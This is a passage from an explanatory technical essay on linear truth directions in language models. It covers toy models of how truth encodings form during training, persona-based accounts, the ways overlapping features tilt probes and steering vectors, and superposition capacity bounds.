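Truth directions come from training, even though the training text isn't labelled as true or false and much of it contains errors. Training only pushes a model to give the actual next token a high probability. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested whether training was necessary by giving Llama-3.1-8B random weights and fitting four kinds of probe to its activations for statements about animals. The probes had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58, little better than chance, whereas all four reached 1.0 on the trained model.

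### Why truth helps to predict text

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models encode whether a statement is true because this helps them predict the next statement. Its truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones. For example, an author who calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore give "flat" a higher probability.

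Their evidence that real text has this pattern is thin. They used *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a collection of articles with labels for whether each event in them happened. Among events with a definite label, 2.09% did not happen. If these were scattered at random, 0.044% of pairs of events from the same article would be pairs in which neither happened, but the actual figure is 0.090%. However, the annotators judged from the text alone. An article that correctly reports that a ceasefire did not take place contains a "false" event but no false statement. The count therefore shows that events that did not happen cluster within articles, but not whether false claims do.

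Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether co-occurrence could produce a truth direction by building that co-occurrence into artificial training data. Each sequence has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, as in "Paris France Tokyo Japan". Every subject has exactly one correct attribute. With probability ρ the sequence is true and both attributes are correct. Otherwise it is false, and both attributes are random draws from the full list of attributes. No other cue, such as style, distinguishes true sequences from false ones.

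Suppose there are 100 countries, half of the sequences are true (ρ = 0.5), and the model has memorized every capital. It has just read "Tokyo" and must predict the next country.

| Text so far | Probability of "Japan" if the model ignores the first statement | Probability of "Japan" if it checks the first statement |
|---|---|---|
| Paris France Tokyo | 0.505 | 0.990 |
| Paris Peru Tokyo | 0.505 | 0.010 |

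The figure of 0.505 is 0.5 for true sequences plus 0.5 × 1/100 for random draws that happen to produce Japan. After "Paris France", a model that checks still can't be certain, because a random draw also produces France one time in 100. The loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Checking the first statement lowers the average loss on the last token from 2.97 to 2.33, using natural logarithms. As the number of attributes grows, the saving approaches

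−ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

This is 0.69 when half of the sequences are true but only 0.06 when 99% are, because a model that always assumes the sequence is true is then rarely wrong.

### How one layer can compute truth

The simplest model in the paper has one attention layer and no MLP. Its attention is fixed, so each position receives the average of what all tokens so far contribute. Every word has an input coordinate, which marks its presence, and an output coordinate, which sets its score as the next token. Each position in the sequence also has a marker coordinate. Training adjusts only the value matrix, which determines what each token contributes. The trained matrix had roughly the following pattern, shown here with all coefficients set to 1:

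| Token | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Paris | out(France) − in(Paris) |
| France | in(Paris) − out(France) |
| Peru | in(Lima) − out(Peru) |

The contributions of "Paris" and "France" cancel, but those of "Paris" and "Peru" leave four terms because the attribute the model predicted differs from the one in the text.

The next step is layer normalization, the rescaling that the formula for the residual stream omitted earlier. It divides the activation by its length. At "France", the activation consists of the word's own input coordinate and the position marker, so its length is √2. At "Peru", it also contains the four leftover terms, each halved by the averaging, and its length is √(2 + 4 × ¼) = √3. Dividing by these lengths leaves the position marker at 0.71 in the true sequence and 0.58 in the false one. A linear probe that reads only this coordinate, with a threshold of 0.64, separates all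 true statements from all false ones. (The example assumes that the contributions of the position markers themselves cancel.)

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no linear probe can separate true statements from false ones without the normalization. Before normalization, the activation is the sum of one vector that depends on the subject and another that depends on the attribute. The activations for "Paris France" and "Lima Peru" therefore have the same sum as those for "Paris Peru" and "Lima France". Any linear probe gives the two true statements the same total score as the two false ones, so, as with XOR, it cannot put both true ones above a threshold and both false ones below.

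The normalization also changes the next prediction. When the model reaches "Tokyo" after "Paris France", the score for France has cancelled, and the normalization enlarges the score for Japan. After "Paris Peru", the score for France remains and equals the score for Japan, and the normalization shrinks both. The model therefore becomes less confident in its memorized answer after a false statement, which lowers the loss.

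A further theorem shows that, in a version of the model without position markers, three large gradient steps are enough to produce the pattern in the value matrix. Two of the steps train the model to predict the first attribute, and one trains it to predict the second. The proof relies almost entirely on true sequences, and the pattern forms even if the training data contains no false ones. In this model, the truth direction is therefore a by-product of how the model recalls facts.

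### Facts first, truth later

Co-occurrence matters more once the model can also learn where to attend. Ravfogel and colleagues trained all parts of a one-layer model, including its attention and the starting vectors of its tokens, on 512 subjects and 512 attributes with ρ = 0.99. Learning had two phases:

- **Memorization.** Within 1,000 batches of 128 sequences, the model predicted more than 99% of the attributes in true sequences correctly. It was just as confident in false sequences, where the memorized answer was almost always wrong.
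- **Truth encoding.** After about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million sequences, a linear probe could suddenly tell true sequences from false ones. At about the same time, the model began to lower the probability of the memorized attribute in false sequences.

This order makes sense because a model cannot detect that "Peru" is wrong before it has learned to predict "France". The second phase may have taken so long to start because it brings little benefit at ρ = 0.99. Higher values of ρ delayed it further, and it still occurred at ρ = 0.999 but not at ρ = 1. In a related experiment with only true sequences, attention settled on the current token, so the model stopped using the first statement. False sequences seem to matter because they make attending to the first statement useful.

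In four of five runs with three-layer models, the truth signal formed at the first attribute, and a later layer copied it to the second subject. LLaMA-2-13B may do something similar when it stores information about a statement at the full stop.

The two phases, memorizing first and separating true from false later, also appeared when Ravfogel and colleagues trained transformers on ordinary sentences. The sentences came from CounterFact, a dataset of simple statements about matters such as where people were born. The researchers paired true statements with true ones and false with false, and trained on one type of fact at a time. The transformers had two to nine layers and included MLPs.

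### Checks in pretrained models

If pretrained models track truth in this way, they should be less likely to answer correctly after reading false statements in a prompt. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-3-8B with statements about which languages people speak. The correct answer was about 4.5 times less probable after two false statements than after two true ones. Moving the activations along the truth direction tended to make the correct answer more probable, even after false statements.

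The drop fits the hypothesis, but random wrong examples are also worse than true ones at showing the model what kind of answer to give, which could explain it too. False context does not always cause a drop. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that an incorrect statement in the prompt can raise the probability of the correct one.

The timing is harder to reproduce. Ravfogel and colleagues examined training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. They measured how often the model completed facts correctly, how well a probe could classify the preceding statements as true or false, and how much more uncertain the model's predictions were after false statements than after true ones.

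| Training step | Facts completed | Probe AUROC | Extra uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 40,000 | 73% | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

They see some sign of the two phases here, since the extra uncertainty keeps growing after memorization levels off. But the gap between the phases has mostly disappeared, and all three measures rise together for most of training. They attribute this to a real model continually encountering new facts, so that it is always memorizing some while already checking others. *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (2024) found instead, over 360 checkpoints of a different training run, that the accuracy of probes on TruthfulQA rose early and then fluctuated.

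Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that layer normalization, the mechanism in their own model, makes truth linearly readable in Pythia. The truth signal there built up gradually over many layers. They present their model as showing one possible way a truth direction can form.

### What the toy model leaves out

The toy model's largest limitation is that it handles only one relation, such as the country of a capital, while real subjects have many attributes. Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and worked in Paris, so a model that cancelled any attribute associated with her would treat "Marie Curie was born in Paris" as true. To treat it as false, the model has to compare "Paris" specifically with her birthplace.

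*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) shows how a model could recall the right attribute. In the paper's construction, a subject's vector contains one attribute vector for each relation, and the MLP picks out the one for the relation being queried. For N subjects and R relations, about R log N dimensions are enough. Small trained models learned similar solutions. When the researchers froze the MLP and gave the subjects new vectors for a new set of facts, the MLP still picked out the right attributes. This mechanism could supply the expected attribute for a comparison, but the paper studies recall and does not show that a truth direction would form as a result.

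It is also unclear why different relations would share a truth direction, as the transfer from number comparisons to Spanish translations suggests they do. One possible reason comes from the one-layer model, whose signal depends on how much is left after cancellation and hardly on which fact caused the mismatch. But Ravfogel and colleagues trained a separate model for each relation in their experiments with natural sentences, and left generalization between relations to future work.

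Another simplification is that the false attributes are random, whereas people often repeat the same mistakes. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. With random errors, an 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 59% of the combined probability of the correct solution and all possible errors, compared with the 50% expected from copying the training frequencies. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the preference disappeared (49%). Krestnikov measured outputs rather than activations, but the result suggests that a toy model trained on consistent falsehoods might not learn to represent them as false. In Ravfogel and colleagues' data, "true" means the attribute that most often follows a subject, so a common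 misconception would count as true.

### Inferring the author

An earlier explanation is based on how models represent authors. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued that a language model can infer properties of a text's likely author and use them to predict what comes next. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, applied this idea to truth. They suggest that truthful authors share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts, which let a model group them into a truthful "persona". The model then infers from the context which persona is writing and continues the text accordingly.

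One test of this used Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. Before the model began its answer to a TruthfulQA question, a linear probe on its activations for the question predicted whether the answer would be truthful. The probe's F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, was about 65%, which was above chance but far from reliable. The activations may reflect the style of the question or a false assumption in it.

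Fine-tuning had a larger effect. Training on truthful answers to some TruthfulQA questions raised the share of truthful answers to other, factually unrelated questions from 39% to 74%, and training on untruthful answers lowered it to 10%. Training on ordinary question-answer pairs did not help. However, many of these questions rest on a false assumption, so a model can improve just by learning to say "no" more often. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the share only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, but untruthful training still lowered it to 31%.

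Joshi and colleagues also trained small transformers on equations from artificial authors. Each operator had two meanings, one of which was randomly chosen to be "true". In one dataset, some authors used the true meaning of almost every operator and others almost never did. In the other, each author was truthful about different operators. Probes generalized better to new operators when the model was trained on the first dataset. When an author had been truthful about three operators, a model trained on data of this kind also predicted that the author would be truthful about a fourth. Arithmetic did not distinguish the "true" meanings from the others, so the models could only have learned which authors agreed with one another.

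Other experiments support the idea that models learn which sources are reliable. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on definitions marked with one of two random tags. Definitions with one tag were always consistent with the rest of the data, and those with the other never were. In later training, the model absorbed new definitions somewhat better when they had the reliable tag. Research on harmful fine-tuning offers similar explanations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trace the spread of misalignment to persona features, and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses the view that models treat harmful training data as evidence about its author.

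### Telling the accounts apart

Both accounts are based on the premise that truthfulness persists through a text, and Ravfogel and colleagues describe theirs as a simple way to quantify the persona idea. The accounts differ in how a model detects truth. The toy model can do so only by comparing the text with a memorized fact, so the signal cannot appear before the attribute and should be missing for facts the model never learned. If models relied on the author's style instead, the signal could appear before a claim is complete and extend to unfamiliar facts. Such models should also mistake a falsehood written in the style of an encyclopedia for a truth.

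To tell true from false statements in the *cities* dataset, a model has to compare the city with the country, which is evidence against style as the only cue. The probe on TruthfulQA questions works before there is an answer to check, which suggests that it relies on something other than fact-checking. But Joshi and colleagues think a model might recognize truthful authors partly by their agreement with known facts. If the persona account includes this feature, the model checks a fact and then draws a conclusion about the author, and the toy model becomes a special case of that account.

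Role-play is hard to explain with simple versions of both accounts. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe for factual answers on Gemma 3 27B, a Google chat model. They then gave the model a scripted conversation in which an AI discussed its own consciousness. Afterwards, the probe scored false answers to questions about that topic as more factual than true ones, while its scores for basic science questions barely changed. When the script had two AIs argue about whether they were conscious, the scores switched back and forth with the speaker. A story that was clearly science fiction had much less effect.

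The results suggest that the model tracks what a particular speaker would assert on a particular topic. A fixed comparison with memorized facts would not change with the speaker, and a single judgement that the author is untruthful would have affected the science questions too. To separate the effects of factual knowledge and speaker reliability, researchers could write true and false statements in reliable and unreliable styles, about facts the model does and does not know, and check which of these differences the truth direction follows.

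## How overlapping features tilt a probe

Suppose a model represents both truth and formality linearly, and researchers train a probe to separate true statements from false ones in a mix of formal and informal styles. If the truth and formality vectors overlap, the probe that classifies the statements best points in a different direction from the truth vector. Researchers use truth directions both to read truth from activations and to change it, and a direction that works well for one purpose can work poorly for the other.

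### Truth and formality in two dimensions

In this example, an activation has two coordinates. Truth has the representation vector (1, 0) and formality has (0.6, 0.8), the same made-up vectors that earlier stood for "cat" and "happy". Each feature now has the value +1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common, so truth and formality are independent.

| Statement | Activation | Readout with (1, 0) | Readout with (0.8, −0.6) |
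|---|---|---|---|
| True, formal | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| True, informal | (0.4, −0.8) | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| False, formal | (−0.4, 0.8) | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| False, informal | (−1.6, −0.8) | −1.6 | −0.8 |

Both probes classify all four statements correctly with a threshold of 0. Style shifts the first probe's readout by 0.6 in either direction, which brings two of the statements within 0.4 of the threshold. The second probe is perpendicular to the formality vector, so style doesn't affect its readout. Its margin, the smallest distance between a readout and the threshold, is 0.8 instead of 0.4, and no other vector of length one has a larger margin. This maximum-margin probe lies about 37° from the truth vector.

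The wider margin helps when activations also vary for other reasons. If we add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 to each coordinate, the probe (1, 0) classifies 92% of statements correctly and the probe (0.8, −0.6) classifies 98% correctly.

Brain researchers encountered the same problem earlier. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes two sensors, one that records a brain signal plus the heartbeat and another that records only the heartbeat. The best way to recover the brain signal is to subtract the second sensor from the first. The classifier therefore gives both sensors equally large weights, although the second records none of the brain signal. A surgeon who used these weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

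### How far a trained probe tilts

Logistic regression starts close to the difference of means and then turns away from it. If the probe vector starts at zero, every statement gets a probability of 0.5, so the first step adds the activations of true statements and subtracts those of false ones with equal weight. With equal numbers of each, this step points from the mean of the false statements to the mean of the true ones, which is the direction (1, 0) in the example. True informal and false formal statements then have the smallest readouts and therefore the largest errors, so they have the most influence on the next steps and turn the probe towards (0.8, −0.6).

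Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this process converges to the maximum-margin direction if a linear probe can separate the training data perfectly and nothing penalizes long probe vectors. Such separation is common with thousands of coordinates and a few hundred statements. But convergence is very slow, and the direction keeps changing long after the probe has classified every training statement correctly. A logistic probe trained with early stopping or a penalty on its length stays closer to the difference of means.

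Measured angles vary widely. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the two directions in a Llama and a Qwen model. Their cosine similarity (1 for parallel vectors, 0 for perpendicular ones), averaged over layers, was 0.98 or 0.99 for compassion. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen, where the angle is the same as in the example. The paper attributes the lower value to a greater overlap between honest and dishonest activations, which means logistic regression can improve its separation of the two more by turning its direction.

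### The difference of means and its correction

With μ⁺ for the mean activation of true statements and μ⁻ for that of false ones, the difference-of-means probe has the vector

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

In the example, formality averages out within each group, so the means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Their difference, θ = (2, 0), points exactly along truth. Marks and Tegmark proposed using this difference as a probe, which they call a mass-mean probe, for this reason. They suspected that superposition makes such overlaps between features typical.

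A vector that matches the stored one can still be a poor classifier. Suppose formality is twice as strong, with the vector (1.2, 1.6). The difference of means is unchanged, but its readout is now proportional to truth + 1.2 × formality, so formality always determines the sign. At a threshold of 0, it classifies 50% of the statements correctly, while (0.8, −0.6) still classifies all of them correctly.

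The correction takes into account how activations vary within each group. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations after subtracting from each the mean of its own group. The corrected probe vector is

b = Σ⁻¹θ

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ shrinks the parts of θ that lie along directions with large variation. This is equivalent to rescaling the activations so that they vary equally in all directions within each group, then taking the difference of means. In the example with noise, the corrected vector points along (0.86, −0.51), about 31° from the truth direction. As the noise shrinks to zero, the vector's direction approaches (0.8, −0.6).

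This is the vector of linear discriminant analysis, which Fisher introduced in 1936. It maximizes the squared gap between the two groups' average readouts, divided by the variance of the readout within the groups. Its link to logistic regression comes from a special case. If both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix Σ, the logarithm of the odds that a statement is true works out to

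θ·Σ⁻¹f + a constant

Logistic regression models these log-odds as b·f + c, so with unlimited data it gives b = Σ⁻¹θ, as Marks and Tegmark prove. If the two covariance matrices differ, the log-odds also contain squared terms, and the two methods may give different results.

In practice, Σ usually has no inverse because there are fewer statements than coordinates. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, therefore use (Σ + λI)⁻¹θ, where I is the identity matrix. The correction weakens as λ grows, and a very large λ gives back the difference of means. They measure λ in units of τ, the average variance per coordinate within the groups. In the example without noise, λ = τ gives a vector 23° from truth, and λ = 10τ gives one 5° away.

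They computed this family of vectors for true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions and for positive and negative reviews, using LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Classification was best near λ = τ, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 at the difference of means. The cosine similarity between the two vectors was 0.25 to 0.46, a much larger tilt than in the Llama and Qwen comparison of compassion and honesty.

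The correction does not always help that much. *AxBench* (2025) tested 500 concepts in text that a language model generated for the benchmark, and found average AUROCs of 0.942 for the difference of means and 0.940 for a trained linear probe. For statements like those in the training set, the corrected probe or logistic regression is still the safer choice, because either can reduce interference that the plain difference of means does not remove.

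A probe vector can also be turned back into an estimate of the representation vector. Haufe and colleagues do this by multiplying it by the covariance matrix of all the activations, true and false together. In the example without noise, this gives

(1.36 × 0.8 − 0.48 × 0.6, 0.48 × 0.8 − 0.64 × 0.6) = (0.8, 0)

which points along truth again.

### Adding or removing a direction

To make a false statement count as true, researchers can add a vector to its activation. Take the false, formal statement at (−0.4, 0.8). Adding (2, 0) moves it to (1.6, 0.8), exactly where a true, formal statement lies. The maximum-margin vector has a side effect, because it is a mixture of both representation vectors:

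(0.8, −0.6) = 1.25 × (1, 0) − 0.75 × (0.6, 0.8)

Adding 1.6 times this vector also raises truth from −1 to +1, but it lowers formality from +1 to −0.2. The activation ends up at (0.88, −0.16), which no statement in the example produces.

Whether this changes the model's output depends on how later layers read formality. The probe (0, 1.25) reads it exactly and would register the whole drop. A layer that used the representation vector (0.6, 0.8) as its probe would register no change, because the added vector is perpendicular to it. Adding (2, 0) instead would raise that layer's readout by 1.2. The geometry alone therefore doesn't determine which vector is better for steering.

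Experiments mostly favour the difference of means for steering. Sadeghi and Becker compared steering vectors at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. For truthfulness, the best classifying vector, near λ = τ, shifted the model's preference for the true answer only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did. For sentiment, vectors between these two seemed to work 27% to 56% better than the difference of means, but this advantage disappeared in two of the three models, and shrank in the third, when they used the same texts to compute the vectors and to test steering. *AxBench* scored steering from 0 to 2 and gave the difference of means 0.239 and the trained probe 0.098, although the two had tied at detection. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. Marks and Tegmark also found that the difference of means usually changed a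 model's true-or-false answers more than logistic regression did.

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) found that adding a probe vector in the ordinary way promoted the intended concept but disturbed other concepts more than a method designed around the model's output probabilities did.

A proof from EleutherAI gives one reason to prefer the difference of means, θ, when researchers don't know how the model reads truth. Any linear predictor that predicts the labels better than a constant guess has a positive dot product with θ, so adding θ always raises its readout. No other direction has this guarantee. For example, suppose θ is (1, 0) and a layer reads truth badly, with the vector (0.5, 1). Adding θ raises the layer's readout by 0.5, but adding (0.8, −0.6) lowers it by 0.2. The result also holds if the model uses a concept that only correlates with the researchers' labels, as long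 as the model's readout of that concept predicts those labels better than a constant guess. The proof covers the sign of the change but not side effects on other features.

The difference of means is also the direction to remove to erase truth. Setting the first coordinate to zero leaves true and false statements with the same mean, so no linear probe can do better than a constant guess. Removing the component along (0.8, −0.6) instead leaves the true statements with an average of 0.6 along the formality vector and the false ones with an average of −0.6, so a linear probe could still partly tell them apart.

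### Transfer and the similarity of two probes

A tilted probe avoids the features that varied in its training data, and these may be the wrong ones to avoid elsewhere. Suppose a second dataset has a single style, but some of its statements mention a number, and this feature has the representation vector (0.6, −0.8). The maximum-margin probe for these statements is (0.8, 0.6). On this dataset, the probe from the first one gives the readout

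0.8 × truth + 0.96 × number

The sign of the probe's output follows the number feature, so the probe is right half of the time. The difference of means is (1, 0) in both datasets and classifies every statement correctly.

This is a reason to use the plain difference of means for transfer, as Marks and Tegmark did. They applied the correction only when they tested a probe on held-out statements from its own training dataset. The advantage is less clear in real models. In LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, the difference of means transferred about as accurately as logistic regression, and in LLaMA-2-7B it did worse. EleutherAI reports that the difference of means is particularly robust when the data changes, but has no theoretical explanation.

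The two datasets share one truth vector and differ only in what interferes with it, but their maximum-margin probes have a cosine similarity of 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.28. Someone who compared the probes might wrongly conclude that the model stores two nearly unrelated kinds of truth.

Garg and colleagues show that accurate reading requires each probe vector to be nearly perpendicular to the *other* features' representation vectors. The representation vectors don't have to be perpendicular to one another, and neither do the probe vectors. In the example, truth and formality are independent features, but their representation vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.6, and their exact probes, (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), have a cosine similarity of −0.6.

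Garg and colleagues take this much further with a construction that needs many dimensions. Start with nearly perpendicular vectors of length one: a vector cᵢ for each feature and two spare ones, u and v. Then set

aᵢ = cᵢ + 3u and bᵢ = cᵢ + 3v

Since u and v are nearly perpendicular to everything else, bᵢ·aⱼ is close to cᵢ·cⱼ, which is 1 for a feature's own probe and close to 0 for any other. Every feature can therefore be read with little interference if the vectors are close enough to perpendicular. Any two probes still have a cosine similarity of about 0.9 because they share the large component 3v. Any two representation vectors also have a cosine similarity of about 0.9. Such high similarity between probes requires long vectors. If all the probes and representation vectors have lengths close to one and the readouts are nearly exact, the probes for different features must be nearly perpendicular.

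Plain cosine similarity between two probes is therefore weak evidence about whether they detect the same feature. Testing each probe on the other's data is more informative. Mahalanobis cosine similarity is meant to improve the comparison by accounting for the covariance of the activations.

### When the other feature correlates with truth

The difference of means recovered the truth vector because formality was independent of truth. In real text, true statements might well be more formal than false ones. Let r be the correlation between the two features, which here is the share of statements on which their values agree minus the share on which they differ. Half the difference of means is then

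(1, 0) + r × (0.6, 0.8)

The table uses the same noise as before. Its last two columns give accuracy only on true informal and false formal statements, whose style suggests the wrong label.

| Correlation r | Angle between θ and truth | Accuracy of θ | Accuracy of Σ⁻¹θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 84% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 17° | 64% | 96% |
| 0.8 | 23° | 55% | 90% |
| 1 | 27° | 50% | 50% |

At r = 0.8, the difference of means is hardly better than guessing on these statements. This would mostly not show up in a test set with the same correlation, since only 10% of its statements are of this kind and overall accuracy would be about 95%. The difference of means also has a larger side effect when used for steering. Adding the whole difference, 2 × (1.48, 0.64), raises truth by 2 and formality by 1.6, while the maximum-margin vector lowers formality by 1.2.

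The correction restores most of the accuracy as long as the style of some statements doesn't match their truth value, but it doesn't recover the representation vector. Converting the maximum-margin probe back with the formula from Haufe and colleagues now gives a vector along (1.48, 0.64), the same contaminated direction as the difference of means. When r = 1, the style always matches the truth value, so the data provide no way to separate the two features.

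*SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for image models, found a similar pattern. Trained classifiers did better where concepts often occurred together, while simpler statistical methods found more accurate directions in cleaner datasets.

Even features that are independent of truth can shift the difference of means by chance. In a sample of 354 statements, the size of the negated Spanish dataset, two independent features typically have a correlation of about 0.05, positive or negative. A feature 20 times as strong as truth would then contribute about as much to the difference of means as truth does. Something similar may have happened in Gemma, where Sadeghi and Becker found that a large part of the difference of means did not help classify answers or steer the model.

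The most direct remedy is to choose statements for which the correlation disappears. Pooling two equally large datasets with r = 0.8 and r = −0.8 gives an average of (1, 0) again. Training on *cities* together with *neg_cities*, or on *larger_than* together with *smaller_than*, can help for this reason. Combining the number comparisons improved transfer, but in LLaMA-2-13B it made the difference of means less effective at changing the model's answers, a result Marks and Tegmark could not explain.

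## How many features fit beside truth, and what reads them best

In the examples so far, only one or two features overlapped with truth. If superposition is as common in language models as many researchers suspect, hundreds of features may be active in a single text, and each may add a little to a truth probe's readout. The total depends on how many are active and whether their contributions cancel.

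### The noise from many small overlaps

Suppose that every representation vector has length one and points in a random direction, and that a probe reads truth with truth's own representation vector. Garg and colleagues work with vectors of this kind, whose d coordinates are each +1/√d or −1/√d at random. The overlap of two such vectors is a sum of d terms, each +1/d or −1/d with equal probability, so it averages zero and has a variance of d × 1/d² = 1/d. If k other features are active with value 1, their contributions are independent and the variances add up to k/d. The typical size of the interference is therefore

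√(k/d)

Truth itself raises the readout by 1. The table applies this to an activation with 4,096 coordinates, as in LLaMA-2-7B, assuming a threshold of ½ and normally distributed interference.

| Other active features | Typical interference | Accuracy of the truth probe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | over 99.99% |
| 100 | 0.16 | 99.9% |
| 400 | 0.31 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 84% |
| 4,096 | 1.00 | 69% |

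Inactive features add nothing to the activation, so the number of features the model stores does not appear in the formula. Accuracy depends on the strength of truth relative to the other active features. With 100 active features, accuracy falls from 99.9% to about 86% if truth's vector is a third as long as the others'.

Correcting the probe for covariance would not help in this case. With many random vectors, activations vary by about the same amount in every direction, so the correction leaves the probe's direction unchanged. Real activations evidently vary less evenly, since the correction greatly improved classification in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments. This suggests that a few high-variance directions caused much of the interference there.

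### When the overlaps add up

The contributions cancel only if their signs are mixed. Suppose the model stores a million random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, and a text activates the 100 features whose overlap with truth is most positive. Their average overlap is about 0.062, so together they add 6.2 to the readout, six times as much as truth does. A random set of 100 features typically adds or subtracts 0.16.

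How wide would a layer have to be to rule this out? Garg and colleagues answer this for m features, each with one fixed probe. They require every readout to be within ε of the feature's value for every possible combination of at most k active features. Up to constant factors that depend on ε, the results are:

| Decoder | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Linear | k² log m are enough |
| Linear | (k² / log k) × log(m/k) are necessary |
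| Nonlinear, using sparsity | k log(m/k) are enough |

The random vectors from before prove that k² log m dimensions are enough. If no two vectors overlap by more than ε/k, then k active features shift a readout by at most ε, even if their effects all have the same sign. The probability that a given pair overlaps by more than μ is at most 2e^(−dμ²/2), so about (4/μ²) log m dimensions keep all pairs below μ. Setting μ = ε/k gives 4k² log m / ε². Because the required width is proportional to log m, doubling the width squares the number of features that fit.

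However, the number of dimensions this guarantee requires grows quickly with k. With a million features and ε = ½, the argument covers only four active features in 4,096 dimensions. Covering 100 active features requires 2.2 million dimensions, more than the million needed to give every feature its own dimension.

Proving that nearly k² dimensions are necessary is harder, because probe vectors can differ from representation vectors, which allows unusual arrangements like the one with long shared components. Garg and colleagues put all the products bᵢ·aⱼ into a table with m rows and m columns. The diagonal entries, which pair each probe with its own feature, must be close to 1. Since the vectors have only d coordinates, the table has rank at most d, meaning that d of its rows determine all the others. A theorem by Noga Alon implies that a low-rank table with ones on the diagonal must have some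 entries elsewhere that are not tiny. Therefore, if d is too small, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.

Turán's theorem, from graph theory, then shows that there are so many such pairs that some probe must respond by more than ε/k to at least 2k other features. At least k of those responses have the same sign, so a text that activates these k features shifts the readout by more than ε.

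Nonlinear decoders need far fewer dimensions than linear probes. One decoder studied in classical compressed sensing finds, for each activation, the feature values with the smallest total absolute value that would produce it. With a million features (m) and 100 of them active (k), it needs about k log(m/k) ≈ 900 dimensions, compared with k² log m ≈ 138,000 for a linear probe, before constant factors. It needs fewer because it identifies the other features active in each text and accounts for their contributions, whereas a linear probe applies the same weights to every text.

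Garg and colleagues prove that yes-or-no features still need nearly k² dimensions, even though a probe only has to put true statements above a threshold and false ones below it. If each probe is scaled to give 1 on its own feature, its threshold must lie below 1, because the probe has to detect that feature when nothing else is active. If the probe also responds by more than 1/k to each of k other features, a text with just those features pushes the readout above 1 and causes a false alarm. A similar argument covers negative responses. Passing the readout through an increasing function, such as the σ of logistic regression, does not help because it keeps the readouts in the same order.

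### Typical texts and single features

Most of this cost comes from the demand to cover every combination. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, compare it with a milder one. Their features are 0 or 1, and a feature counts as detected if its linear readout exceeds a threshold. If the features switch on independently at random and their vectors are spread evenly enough, thresholds identify exactly the active ones with high probability, for up to about d / log m active features. If the thresholds must work for every combination, the number falls to about √d for the most evenly spread vectors and √(d / log m) for random ones. (All of these leave out constant factors.)

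For random combinations, a linear readout needs on the order of k log m dimensions, close to what the nonlinear search needs for all combinations. A linear probe should therefore perform almost as well on typical texts. The worst case matters more if someone looks for inputs that fool the probe.

Reading one feature is also easier than reading all of them. With 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions, the truth probe misclassifies about one statement in 1,500. At the same error rate, a layer that read a million features would produce nearly 700 false positives per text, alongside the 100 features that are really active. By the same estimate, all million readouts can be right at once only if no more than about 40 features are active.

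### Does truth meet the assumptions?

A model with 4,096 dimensions could reserve one for truth and pack its other features into the remaining 4,095. This would leave the other features almost as much room and keep truth free of interference. The capacity bounds apply to reading every feature at once, which no layer has to do. As Garg and colleagues point out, the next layer has only as many linear probes as it has neurons. The bounds therefore do not imply that truth is hard to read, and an accurate truth probe is not evidence against superposition.

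Whether a network would reserve a dimension for a feature may depend on how often the feature is active. Shi and colleagues review a toy model by Scherlis and colleagues (2022) in which this depends on the feature's kurtosis, the average fourth power of its centred values divided by the square of their variance. In this model, only features with a kurtosis above 3 share dimensions, while the others get a whole dimension or none, depending on their importance.

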